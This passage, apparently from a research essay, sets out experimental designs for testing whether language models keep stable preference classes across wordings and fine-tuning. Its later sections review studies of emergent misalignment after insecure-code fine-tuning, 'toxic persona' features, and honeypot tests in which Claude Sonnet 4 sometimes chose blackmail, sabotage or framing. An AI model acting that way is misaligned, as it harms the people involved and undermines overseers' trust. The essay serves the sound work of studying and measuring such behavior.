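Abels and colleagues found a larger gap between games and simple choice tasks. They gave three language models 15 simple tasks, including the choices that Bruhin and colleagues had given students. In the control condition, all three models valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own in these tasks, but gave it almost no weight in any game. The gap remained in the final round, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more than its choices in the simple tasks predicted. The students' choices, by contrast, had helped predict their behavior in other games.

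The gap could mean that every session has one profile that depends on the format, or that each language model has a generous class and a selfish class, with the selfish one more common in games. Abels and colleagues pooled all the episodes for each combination, so we can't tell from their estimates which explanation is right. Each episode also started in a fresh context, so no session can be followed from one game to the next. Researchers could fix this by having the language model write a paragraph first and then branching that session into all three games.

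### From surveys to conversations

In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) studied a bigger change of task. They gave personas to nine open models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, surveyed each persona's opinion on a topic such as taxes, and then had pairs discuss it. Another language model rated each pair's agreement from 1 to 5.

With Gemma 3 12B, agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same survey score to 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends of the scale, so the survey predicted the conversation better than the overall average would have. But agreement averaged 4.8 for pairs who both strongly liked something and only 2.6 for pairs who both strongly disliked it. None of the more detailed tests succeeded for more than one of the nine models.

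Mooney and colleagues conclude that the personas are not behaviorally coherent. But their tests rely on theories of how people behave, including the theory that a shared dislike unites people as much as a shared liking. A language model could have stable preferences and still not fit that theory if it tends to argue whenever a conversation is negative. The rating model may also have scored shared criticism lower than shared praise. A joint-class test avoids this problem because it estimates the link between the tasks from the data instead of taking it from a theory about people.

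### Crossing the wordings

An experimenter who varies one feature of the wording at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. A crossed design tests every combination. For example, four paraphrases, two option orders, two sets of labels and two temperatures make 32 conditions. The experimenter can use a hundred saved texts as the units, branch each one into all 32 conditions, and pose the same eight dilemmas in every branch. That takes 25,600 choices, or twice as many if the experimenter runs everything twice to measure how much the results vary when nothing changes.

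The analyst fits the classes within each condition and matches them across conditions by profile. A persistent class should have the same profile under every paraphrase. Reversing the options or changing their labels should make no difference if the analyst counts choices by the content of the chosen option instead of its position or letter. A higher temperature should move every profile towards 50%, but the same texts should still be grouped together.

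After matching the classes, the analyst can measure how much of the membership depends on the wording. Let m be 1 if text i belongs to the child-first class under wording w on run r, and 0 otherwise:

$$m_{iwr}=\mu+a_i+b_w+c_{iw}+e_{iwr}$$

Here μ is the overall share of the child-first class. The other terms divide the variation in membership into four parts:

| Source of most of the variation | Meaning |
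|---|---|
| The text (a) | Each text keeps its class when the wording changes |
| The wording (b) | The wording sets the class, whatever the text |
| The combination of text and wording (c) | A text's class under one wording is a poor guide to its class under another |
| The run (e) | Classification error, or a class that the language model redraws each time |

If the child-first class contains 90% of the texts under one wording and 10% under another, the wording accounts for 64% of the variation in class membership. With shares of 60% and 40%, it accounts for only 4%. Classification error makes the wording look less important than it is. If the analyst assigns texts to the right class 85% of the time, the 64% shrinks to about 31%. The corrections for classification error described earlier apply here. A mixture model in which the class shares depend on the wording can estimate the effect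 without assigning any text to a class.

If the wording fixes the class completely, fitting each condition separately will find only one class in each. For example, the language model might save the child with probability 0.8 in every text under one paraphrase and 0.3 in every text under another. An analyst who pooled the conditions would find two clear classes with equal shares, but each class would simply correspond to one paraphrase. This would show that the model responds to the paraphrase, and that results from one paraphrase don't predict results from the other. Analysts should therefore fit both the pooled data and the separate conditions, and compare the number of classes.

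The experiment should also include a change that ought to move units to another class. Otherwise a measure too crude to detect any change would seem to show perfect stability. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) uses this kind of design, although its clusters are ways of solving problems, not preferences. It takes 50 mathematics problems and adds 100 paraphrases and 130 prompts that request a particular approach. The cluster hypothesis fails for a language model if requesting an approach changes the cluster in fewer than 30% of cases, or if paraphrases change it at least as often as the requests do. For preference classes, the deliberate change could be an instruction to save as many people as possible.

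### Evidence on moral judgments

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how various changes in wording affect language models' moral judgments. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another language model rewrote the dilemmas without changing the conflict. Surface edits removed a sentence, or changed or added a trivial detail. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon.

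Four older language models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. On a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the procedure by asking for the explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions to the system prompt, or giving no instructions and inferring the verdict from the model's advice. The table shows how often the verdict changed. The first row is the percentage of dilemmas on which three identical runs did not all give the same verdict.

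| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen 2.5 72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, three runs | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55.0% |

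Surface edits probably change a few verdicts, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect is mostly within the noise. Their conclusion holds on average, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict almost twice as often after a surface edit as the noise figure would suggest. That figure is also too high for this comparison, because three runs are more likely to disagree with each other than one new run is to differ from the majority.

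They also conclude that the procedure matters more than the content, but the two samples are not directly comparable. In the full set, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and these verdicts were by far the most stable. The smaller sample had equal numbers of all four verdicts, so less stable verdicts made up a larger share of it. The 55% for no instructions includes errors in inferring the verdict, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time. Changing the point of view also meant changing the instructions, so not all of the 24.3% comes from the way the story was told.

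Even with these reservations, changing the procedure clearly affects the verdicts. Across the three procedures that asked for a verdict, two verdicts on the same text agreed 67.6% of the time (kappa 0.55). An experimenter who reworded the dilemmas but always used the same procedure would miss this effect.

A verdict can change without the class changing. Verdicts changed most often on dilemmas where repeated runs already varied, as we would expect if a model had a single utility function and the options were nearly equal. When a change of procedure affected whether the narrator was at fault, it usually cleared the narrator (1,715 changes, against 395 in the opposite direction). This could be a shift towards leniency in every class, or a move from a strict class to a lenient one. Telling these apart requires several dilemmas per session, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked about one dilemma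 at a time.

### Model or wording?

Huang and colleagues, whose study of travel preferences appeared earlier, conclude that outcomes depend more on the choice of language model than on the wording of the prompt. They used nine open-weight models and three domains (air travel, restaurants and household products). Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with nothing in common. For travel, it gave these averages for the Llama models:

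| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 8B and 405B models | 0.50 |
| 8B and 70B models | 0.47 |
| 70B and 405B models | 0.36 |
| Travellers of different ages | 0.33 |
| Regional and hub airports | 0.31 |
| Travellers with different education | 0.26 |
| With and without a persona | 0.13 |
| Repeated runs of the 8B model | 0.48 |
| Repeated runs of the 70B model | 0.17 |
| Repeated runs of the 405B model | 0.15 |

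The repeated runs weaken the conclusion. Two answers from the 8B model to the same prompt differed about as much as its answers did from those of the larger models. The comparison between models used only one answer per persona from the 8B model, so noise could explain most of the two largest figures. The difference between the 70B and 405B models is well above the noise, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its confidence interval overlaps those for age and airport. When they pooled 20 answers to a single prompt, the Llama models differed by only 0.17 to 0.33.

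The prompt changes in the table aren't paraphrases, either. They change who is travelling or from where, and a sensible chooser should respond to that. Huang and colleagues did test five paraphrases and 15 orders of the airport list, and summary figures such as the number of destinations varied by about 10% on average. Such figures can stay the same while the destinations change. Chicago O'Hare was among the five most likely destinations in all 15 orders, but Denver was among them in only ten.

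Stronger prompts can matter more than the choice of model. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games, and telling them to be selfish or unselfish affected their play more than the model or the version of the game did. Whether the model or the prompt matters more therefore depends on which ones the experimenter compares.

The probabilities that a language model states can also differ greatly from its choices. In a pilot test, Huang and colleagues asked the 70B model 300 times to name a single destination from Indianapolis. It named O'Hare every time at temperature 0.2 and 97% of the time at 1.0. But when it stated probabilities, it gave its most likely destination only about 17%. Treating the stated probabilities as class shares would therefore overstate the variety in the model's choices.

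### Stable averages and class membership

Several studies compare a language model's average answers across domains. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) finds that every language model it examines puts exploration and growth above benevolence and connection in every context tested. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the average values of ten language models in five kinds of scenario and finds more variation, with the scenarios about relationships and ethics forming a group apart from the rest. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide a sum, but contributed less than people did to a public good.

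These averages don't show whether classes persist. In the earlier example, the average stayed at 55% even though all hundred opening prompts changed class. Suppose that 70% of sessions put growth first in advice about work, and 70% do so in advice about family. The sessions that put growth first in both could make up anything from 40% to 70% of the total. A difference between the averages doesn't show that sessions changed class either, since they could all keep their class while the new task changed every profile. Testing whether classes persist requires choices from the same unit in both tasks.

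*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes earlier research on language models' values as largely about aggregate profiles, stability across prompts, and gaps between stated and revealed values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) comes closer to comparing class profiles, because it infers value preferences from responses and compares them across response lengths and domains. But none of the studies in this section followed the members of a preference class from one domain or wording to another.

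The closest work follows a hidden state through a session, but it studies correct answers instead of preferences. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of tasks without clearing the conversation. They assumed that each session moved between several hidden states with fixed probabilities, and that each state had its own success rates. They fitted this model to the first 70% of the tasks and predicted the results of the rest. Allowing several states improved the predictions for Claude on reasoning tasks and for GPT-5.2 on coding tasks.

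In each domain, the same hidden state governed two sets of tasks, as in the shared version of the joint model. However, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues did not compare this with a version that had a separate state for each set, and they cleared the conversation between reasoning and coding. A run of difficult tasks could also look like a lasting state. Giving the language model the same tasks in the same order, each in a fresh context, would reveal this, because failures caused by the tasks would still cluster. A study of preference classes needs the same control, since a run of dilemmas with unusually appealing children would make any session look child-first for a while.

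## Following classes through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, changes a language model's weights, whereas changing the task or the wording does not. An experimenter can save checkpoints during fine-tuning and present the same dilemmas to each one after the same opening prompts. Each checkpoint is then a measurement occasion, and the opening prompts are the units that may change class.

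### What fine-tuning can change

In the rescue example, half the prompts are child-first and half are number-first, and the language model saves the child 55% of the time overall. Suppose fine-tuning lowers that figure to 53%. Any one of these changes would explain it:

| What changed | Example | Result of fitting each checkpoint separately |
|---|---|---|
| The class shares | The child-first class shrinks from 50% to 46% of the prompts | Same profiles, different shares |
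| One class profile | The child-first class saves the child 76% of the time instead of 80% | Same shares, one profile moves |
| The set of classes | 5% of the prompts, half from each class, join a new class that saves the child 15% of the time | The later checkpoint needs a third class |
| The scale | All utility differences halve, so the two classes save the child 67% and 40% of the time | Same shares, both profiles move towards 50% |

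If training removes a class, only the earlier checkpoint needs it.

Small samples can make these patterns hard to tell apart. With a hundred prompts, the new class in the third row would have only five members, probably too few to justify a separate class under BIC. A two-class fit would put those five in the number-first class, which would then seem to have grown to about 52% of the prompts and to save the child slightly less often than before. Detecting the pattern in the last row also requires dilemmas with several attributes, because the scale test described earlier compares several coefficients per class.

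Training might also move every prompt a little at each step, rather than switching prompts one at a time between fixed profiles. The first and last checkpoints may not be enough to tell which happened. Suppose all the prompts are child-first before training and number-first after it, and halfway through, the language model saves the child 55% of the time on average. If prompts switch one at a time, half of them are still child-first at that point, so in twenty dilemmas the model saves the child about 16 times after some prompts and about 6 times after others. If all the prompts drift together, it saves the child about 11 times after nearly every prompt. The counts vary by only about two either way, so a hundred prompts would easily be enough to tell two clusters from one.

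### Why the shares do not reveal movement

If the child-first share falls from 60% to 50%, at least a tenth of the prompts have changed class.

Let a and b be the child-first shares at the two checkpoints, and let q be the proportion of prompts that are child-first at both. The proportion that are child-first at least once is a + b − q, so the proportion that are number-first at both is 1 − a − b + q. Adding the two groups that kept their class gives

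$$\text{stayed}=q+(1-a-b+q)=1-a-b+2q$$

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, this is 2q − 0.1. The overlap q can't be larger than the smaller share, 0.5. It can't be smaller than 0.1 either, because groups containing 60% and 50% of the same prompts must have at least 10% in common. The proportion that stayed can therefore be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. These are the two extremes for a hundred prompts, with random reassignment in between:

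| | Child-first both times | Child-first, then number-first | Number-first, then child-first | Number-first both times | Kept their class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most movement | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10% |
| Classes redrawn at random | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Least movement | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 90% |

In general, the proportion that stayed lies between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. This range is narrow only when one class is very large. If its share falls from 95% to 90%, between 85% and 95% of the prompts must have kept their class. Measuring the shares at intermediate checkpoints does not narrow the range, because any set of intermediate shares is compatible with every proportion in it.

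### Linking a unit at one checkpoint to a unit at the next

The experimenter therefore needs something that identifies the same unit at both checkpoints. A saved prefix is the most exact link because its text stays the same. If the input format is also the same, any change in the choice probabilities comes from the new weights. However, an earlier checkpoint wrote the text, and the fine-tuned model might never write anything like it. All the old prefixes could keep their class while the fine-tuned model's own conversations mostly start in a different class. To check for this, the experimenter can have each checkpoint write a set of prefixes, then test both checkpoints on each set.

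A persona prompt does not have this problem, but fine-tuning may affect how well the language model plays any persona. If the nurse's assistant goes from child-first to number-first, the persona's preferences may have changed, or the model may have stopped following the persona prompt. Questions about the nurse's assistant's work would help to distinguish the two, because the answers should not depend on its preferences.

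Using the same items at each checkpoint links the profiles of the classes but not their members, so an experimenter may see the answers to one dilemma change without knowing which prompts were responsible. Training also affects the answers to some items more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning harmed behavior much more on some questions than on others. They could predict the scores on individual questions from the model's internal activations before the fine-tuning. An experimenter who replaces the items between checkpoints could therefore mistake a difference between items for an effect of training.

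### Values during post-training

Post-training turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models during this process. At every checkpoint, the model answered each of 550 questions (50 on each of 11 topics) five times. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

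Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised the neutral share by only one point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts matched the data sets, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

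The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it causes little or no drift with standard data sets. But in their figures, support on climate change rose by 20 points with one algorithm (PPO) and 27 with another (SimPO). A third algorithm, DPO, raised support for immigration by 53 points with synthetic pairs in which the favoured answer supported immigration and the other opposed it.

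These averages fit a shift in class shares, a change in a class's profile or a continuous drift. The 38-point rise could mean that over a third of the questions switched to a neutral answer, or that every question became 38 points more likely to get one. It could also be partly a change of scale, since a model that takes sides less often may still lean the same way when it does. The five answers per question allow a partial check. Suppose half of all answers are neutral. If half the questions always get a neutral answer and the rest never do, the five answers to each question will be all neutral or all non-neutral. If every answer is a coin toss, that will happen for only about 6% of questions. But each context contained only one question, so even the raw answers can't show whether the model consistently took one set of positions in one group of contexts.

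Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, deliberately put two sets of preferences into the training data. They chose 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and built eleven training sets in which the share of answers from one party ranged from 0% to 100%. They did the same for education and religion. On questions whose paraphrases had been in the training data, three language models favoured the majority side more than the data did. The shift was smaller on other questions, so dilemmas for tracking classes should not resemble the training examples.

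If the models had split into two classes with the same shares as the data, their average answer probabilities would have matched the mix. They didn't, even when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead of each model's top answer. The majority class could have grown larger than its share of the data. A single blended preference with a higher scale could also produce this result, since doubling the log odds turns a 70–30 split into 84–16. Telling these explanations apart would require asking several questions in each session and checking whether the Democratic answers occur together.

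Liu and colleagues also show that two checkpoints with similar preferences can respond differently to later attempts to change those preferences. They took versions of Llama 3.1 8B that favoured Democratic answers after three stages of training and tried to shift them toward Republican answers. The table shows how often a Democratic answer became a Republican one, grouped by what the model had favoured after the first stage.

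| Preference after the first stage | Prompt told the model to pick the Republican answer | Researchers partly undid the last stage | Further fine-tuning on Republican answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54% | 8% | 41% |
| Democratic | 11% | 6% | 28% |
| Republican | 6% | 57% | 83% |

The 57% is unsurprising, because undoing part of the last stage brings a model closer to what it was before. The 83% is more interesting because it suggests that the earlier preference matters too, while standard latent transition analysis assumes that the next class depends only on the current one. But "Democratic" covered every model with an agreement score above 0.6, so the models that started Republican may have been less firmly Democratic at the end.

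### When emergent misalignment appears

Fine-tuning can change behavior far beyond the subject of the training examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It looks as if a new class appeared, or one that used to be very small grew.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied when misalignment appears during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each, and had another language model rate 720 sentence completions from each version. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code with both seeds. In the seven training runs with a significant effect, the models had learned an average of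 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant.

This suggests that learning the task and becoming misaligned are partly separate. It is weaker evidence of a sudden change, because a gradual change would also go undetected until it was large enough to be significant. The ratings are also averages, which can hide how individual answers changed. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the insecure version scored 3.06 points lower than the secure one on a ten-point scale. Roughly three answers in ten might have dropped from the top of the scale to the bottom, as a shift in class shares would predict, or every answer might have become three points worse. Individual ratings at successive checkpoints could show which happened.

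### Persona directions

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. They selected 1,000 features in GPT-4o, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested whether each one affected behavior. The feature with the strongest effect was one they call the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them.

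Wang and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on data from before the fine-tuning, so the persona was probably already there. That fits a shift in shares, in which a rare class becomes common. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some misaligned models. However, the strength of the persona feature can vary continuously. Wang and colleagues averaged its activity over a set of prompts, and the average would be the same if the feature were very active in half the answers or moderately active in all of them. A histogram of its activity in individual answers would be better evidence about classes, because it would show whether there were two peaks or one.

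Wang and colleagues also found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. This quick recovery suggests that the original class was still available and only its share had changed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round did misalign the model again. Earlier researchers had taken a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes as a sign of an abrupt transition. Rao and colleagues found this turn in the first phase of training but not in the later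 ones.

A persona direction is also distinct from a class. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrained the internal features linked to misalignment during fine-tuning. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued. The model could evidently produce similar behavior in another way, so an experimenter who tracked only the original features might wrongly conclude that the class had disappeared.

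In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) come closest to distinguishing changed shares from changed profiles. If fine-tuning only makes a dark persona more common, the language model should still play other personas as well as before. To test this, they gave the same 100 persona prompts to four language models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on secure code, and after fine-tuning on insecure code. Under each persona, a model rated each of 30 statements about morality ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

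In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the rating scale rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 48% after secure code. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency across repeated ratings fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. Noise alone would have pulled the personas' average ratings together, but after insecure code the differences between them grew by 70% on average. A higher scale would have made repeated ratings more consistent, so no single change of scale explains both results. At least some of the profiles must therefore have changed.

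Prompts may have changed class as well. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, its repeated ratings of the same statement under the same persona differed by four or five points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with none before. A persona that switches between classes could produce such jumps. But each rating came from a separate query, so we can't tell whether jumps on different statements come from the same switch.

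Costa and Vicente then compared the activations that 1,000 persona prompts produced in Qwen3-235B. They measured how many directions the variation between personas takes up:

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction i. The participation ratio, PR, is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and 1 if one direction has all the variance. Moving every persona the same distance towards a dark persona would leave PR unchanged. In the model's last layer, PR fell 10.5% after fine-tuning on insecure code, about seven percentage points more than after secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two conditions was only half a percentage point, and each condition had one training run. The result counts against a uniform shift but not against movement between classes, because PR can fall if some personas move towards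 the dark one and others do not.

Costa and Vicente's data could support a more direct test, since the same personas answered before and after fine-tuning. An analyst could sort the 100 personas into classes at each checkpoint, match the classes across checkpoints and estimate a transition matrix. The change from the original model to the secure version would show how much movement between classes ordinary fine-tuning causes. They have published the data, so this test would require no new queries.

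### How far alignment training carries over

Training meant to improve behavior raises the same question, because a model may behave better only in situations like those it trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with "honeypots", fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts of good behavior in similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also contained careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

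A data set of 3 million tokens did as well as the one with 85 million. In the smaller set, the user rather than the AI faced a dilemma and asked for advice. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on honeypot-like scenarios lowered misbehavior in the honeypots but not on held-out audits. Such training may move one kind of prompt into a better class without changing the class of other kinds.

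Two of their findings fit this interpretation. In a sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was partly reverting to how AIs behave in fiction. After they trained models on documents about Claude's values, the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. Separate classes for Claude and for AIs in general would produce both results, but so would a single utility function that depends on names.

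The honeypot rates can't distinguish between these accounts, because each run yields only one verdict. Kutasov and colleagues also followed four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and found that the benefits of the earlier training persisted. This is evidence that average behavior lasts, but again not that class membership is stable.

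Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reporting that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' account, since their best results come from the most successful of many data sets. If Lindsey is right about the usual case, an old class may survive in contexts that neither the training nor the tests covered. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore become less useful for identifying class membership, and internal activations more important.

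### A feasible study

None of these studies estimated how many units changed class between checkpoints, but a small research group could do so with an open model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. OLMo 3 7B is a good candidate because Chawla and colleagues found more than one component in its moral choices. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) has already used fitted models of choice to study how a language model changes during reinforcement learning.

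The published checkpoints would show what happens in ordinary training, but successive stages differ in many ways at once, so the experimenter should also fine-tune copies of one checkpoint. Some copies would be trained on examples about subjects other than rescue that favour helping the larger number of people, and control copies would be trained on examples without that preference. Rao and colleagues' experience shows that the examples in the two sets need to be similar in length. Training with three random seeds for each set would show whether a result depends on one lucky run. Saving ten checkpoints per run, closer together near the start, would catch changes as early as those in Bhatia and colleagues' study.

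At each checkpoint, the experimenter would give the language model 40 new rescue dilemmas after each of 200 opening prompts, with the options in both orders. That makes 16,000 choices per checkpoint and 960,000 for the 60 checkpoints. If each input is about 200 tokens, one modern graphics processor could process them all in about a day. With open weights, the experimenter can also read the probability of each one-token answer instead of sampling answers, which removes most of the noise.

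If the profiles are as distinct as 0.8 and 0.3, classification based on forty dilemmas would put fewer than one prompt in a thousand in the wrong class. Real profiles may be closer together, so the analyst should also classify each prompt twice at the same checkpoint, using a different half of the dilemmas each time. The rate of disagreement between the two results shows how much of the apparent movement between classes is due to measurement error. If 90% of prompts truly keep their class, a sample of 200 would estimate that proportion with a margin of error of about four percentage points, whereas class shares alone can leave it anywhere from 10% to 90%.

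If the same prompts change class with all three seeds, something about those prompts makes them susceptible. If different prompts change with each seed, the experimenter may be able to predict what proportion will change, but not which ones. The experimenter could also record the activations for each prompt and check whether they jump along a persona direction at the same checkpoint as the choices change. One-token answers would miss any class that a session acquires as the model writes, so for a smaller set of prompts, the experimenter should have the model write a paragraph first, save the text, and then present several dilemmas, each in a separate continuation of that text.

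## Deciding what counts against a persistent class

A retest may find the same two profiles, with most units still in the same class, even though the language model has no preference classes. A class that persists can also seem to have disappeared. The analyst therefore needs to know which further observations would show whether an apparent persistence or disappearance is real.

### A continuous trait cut into bins

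A mixture model sorts units into groups even if the units differ only by degree, in which case the groups are bins cut from a continuous range, such as low, middle and high. These bins can look very stable because a unit with a lasting high tendency lands in the high bin at every retest.

In an earlier example, two equal classes chose option A with probability 0.9 and 0.1, and two choices from the same session agreed 82% of the time. A continuous trait can produce the same figure. Suppose each session has its own probability p of choosing A, which comes from a beta distribution, a common family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. If both parameters of the distribution equal a, the average of p is 0.5, and two choices agree with probability

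$$P(\text{agree})=2E[p^2]=\frac{a+1}{2a+1}$$

This is 0.82 when a is 0.281. Most sessions then lean strongly one way or the other, but every intermediate tendency also occurs.

Collecting more two-choice sessions would not distinguish the two explanations. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) show in *Learning Populations of Parameters* that t choices per unit reveal only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. Two choices per session therefore reveal only the averages of p and p², which are the same under both explanations.

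Four choices do separate them. If there are two classes, all four choices are the same with probability 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 0.656. For the continuous trait, the probability is

$$2E[p^4]=2\cdot\frac{a}{2a}\cdot\frac{a+1}{2a+1}\cdot\frac{a+2}{2a+2}\cdot\frac{a+3}{2a+3}=0.672$$

| Four choices in a session | Two classes | Continuous trait |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| Three to one | 29.5% | 23.1% |
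| Two to two | 4.9% | 9.7% |

An analyst who counted only the sessions with four identical choices would need about 7,700 sessions to separate the explanations by three standard errors. Counting the even splits instead would take about 180 sessions if there are two classes and about 340 if the trait is continuous.

However, this comparison assumes that the analyst considers only two classes. Three classes that choose A with probability 0.96, 0.50 and 0.04 (rounded), with shares of 38%, 24% and 38%, would match the continuous trait exactly for up to five choices per session. In general, K classes can match any spread of the trait exactly if each session has at most 2K − 1 choices.

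The best check is therefore to collect more choices per session and count the classes again. If there are really two classes, the count stays at two, whereas a continuous trait seems to need more classes as choices are added. With twenty choices per session, the language model would choose A between 7 and 13 times in 15% of sessions if the trait were continuous, but in only 0.2% if there were two classes. The three-class imitation of a continuous trait also fails, because all twenty choices would agree in 33% of sessions instead of 43%.

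Questionnaire data from people can yield classes that are only bins along a continuous trait. Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, asked 548 people how well adjectives such as "talkative" described them. A three-class model divided them into high, moderate and low extraversion, but a single continuous trait fitted better (BIC 10,063 against 10,464). *The Latent Structure of Interpersonal Problems* compares the two kinds of model in four samples. Continuous dimensions fitted and predicted better than classes. One criterion for choosing the number of classes favoured few, while the others favoured the largest number available.

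There may also be two classes with some variation within each. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge ten times whether each answer matched a reference. Human labels showed which answers did match, so the true classes were known. In a simple two-class model, a language model is equally likely to accept every answer in a class. This model overstated the gap between the two acceptance rates in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and data set, by a median of 0.31. Adding one parameter for variation within classes reduced the median error to 0.13.

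Estimating that parameter takes more choices per unit. Zhang and Martinez prove that four choices can leave two different solutions, while five are enough for almost all parameter values. An analyst who leaves the parameter out may find two well-separated classes with confident memberships when the real classes overlap heavily.

### Response habits

A language model may tend to choose whichever option comes first. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that an AI shopping agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the sales cue under test had little effect. Buchanan and Foster likewise found that position matters most when two options have similar utilities. If an experimenter always lists the child first, sessions with a strong habit of choosing the first option will look like a child-first class, and the class will return at every retest that uses the same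 order.

Averaging the results from both option orders removes the model's habit of favoring one position from the average, but not from the individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that using one option order instead of all three changed the model's overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, even though the position of the options alone decided whether the model abstained or answered on 7.8% of the items.

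The analyst should therefore compare the two orders within each unit. Suppose the language model saves the child 90% of the time when the child comes first. If it still does so when the child comes second, it prefers the child, but if the figure falls to 10%, the model prefers whichever option comes first. Option labels such as "A" need a separate test, because *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that language models favour particular letters more strongly than particular positions. One study it describes found a preference for "A" across 43 models even with the options in random order.

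A second experiment by Arias and colleagues suggests another control. The same 548 people rated how well seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Three classes fitted these answers much better than a continuous trait did. People in the first class (51%) scattered their ratings, those in the second (41%) mostly gave the lowest rating, and those in the third (8%) mostly gave the middle one. The model sorted people into these classes more cleanly than into the extraversion classes, so clean separation isn't evidence that a class reflects preferences.

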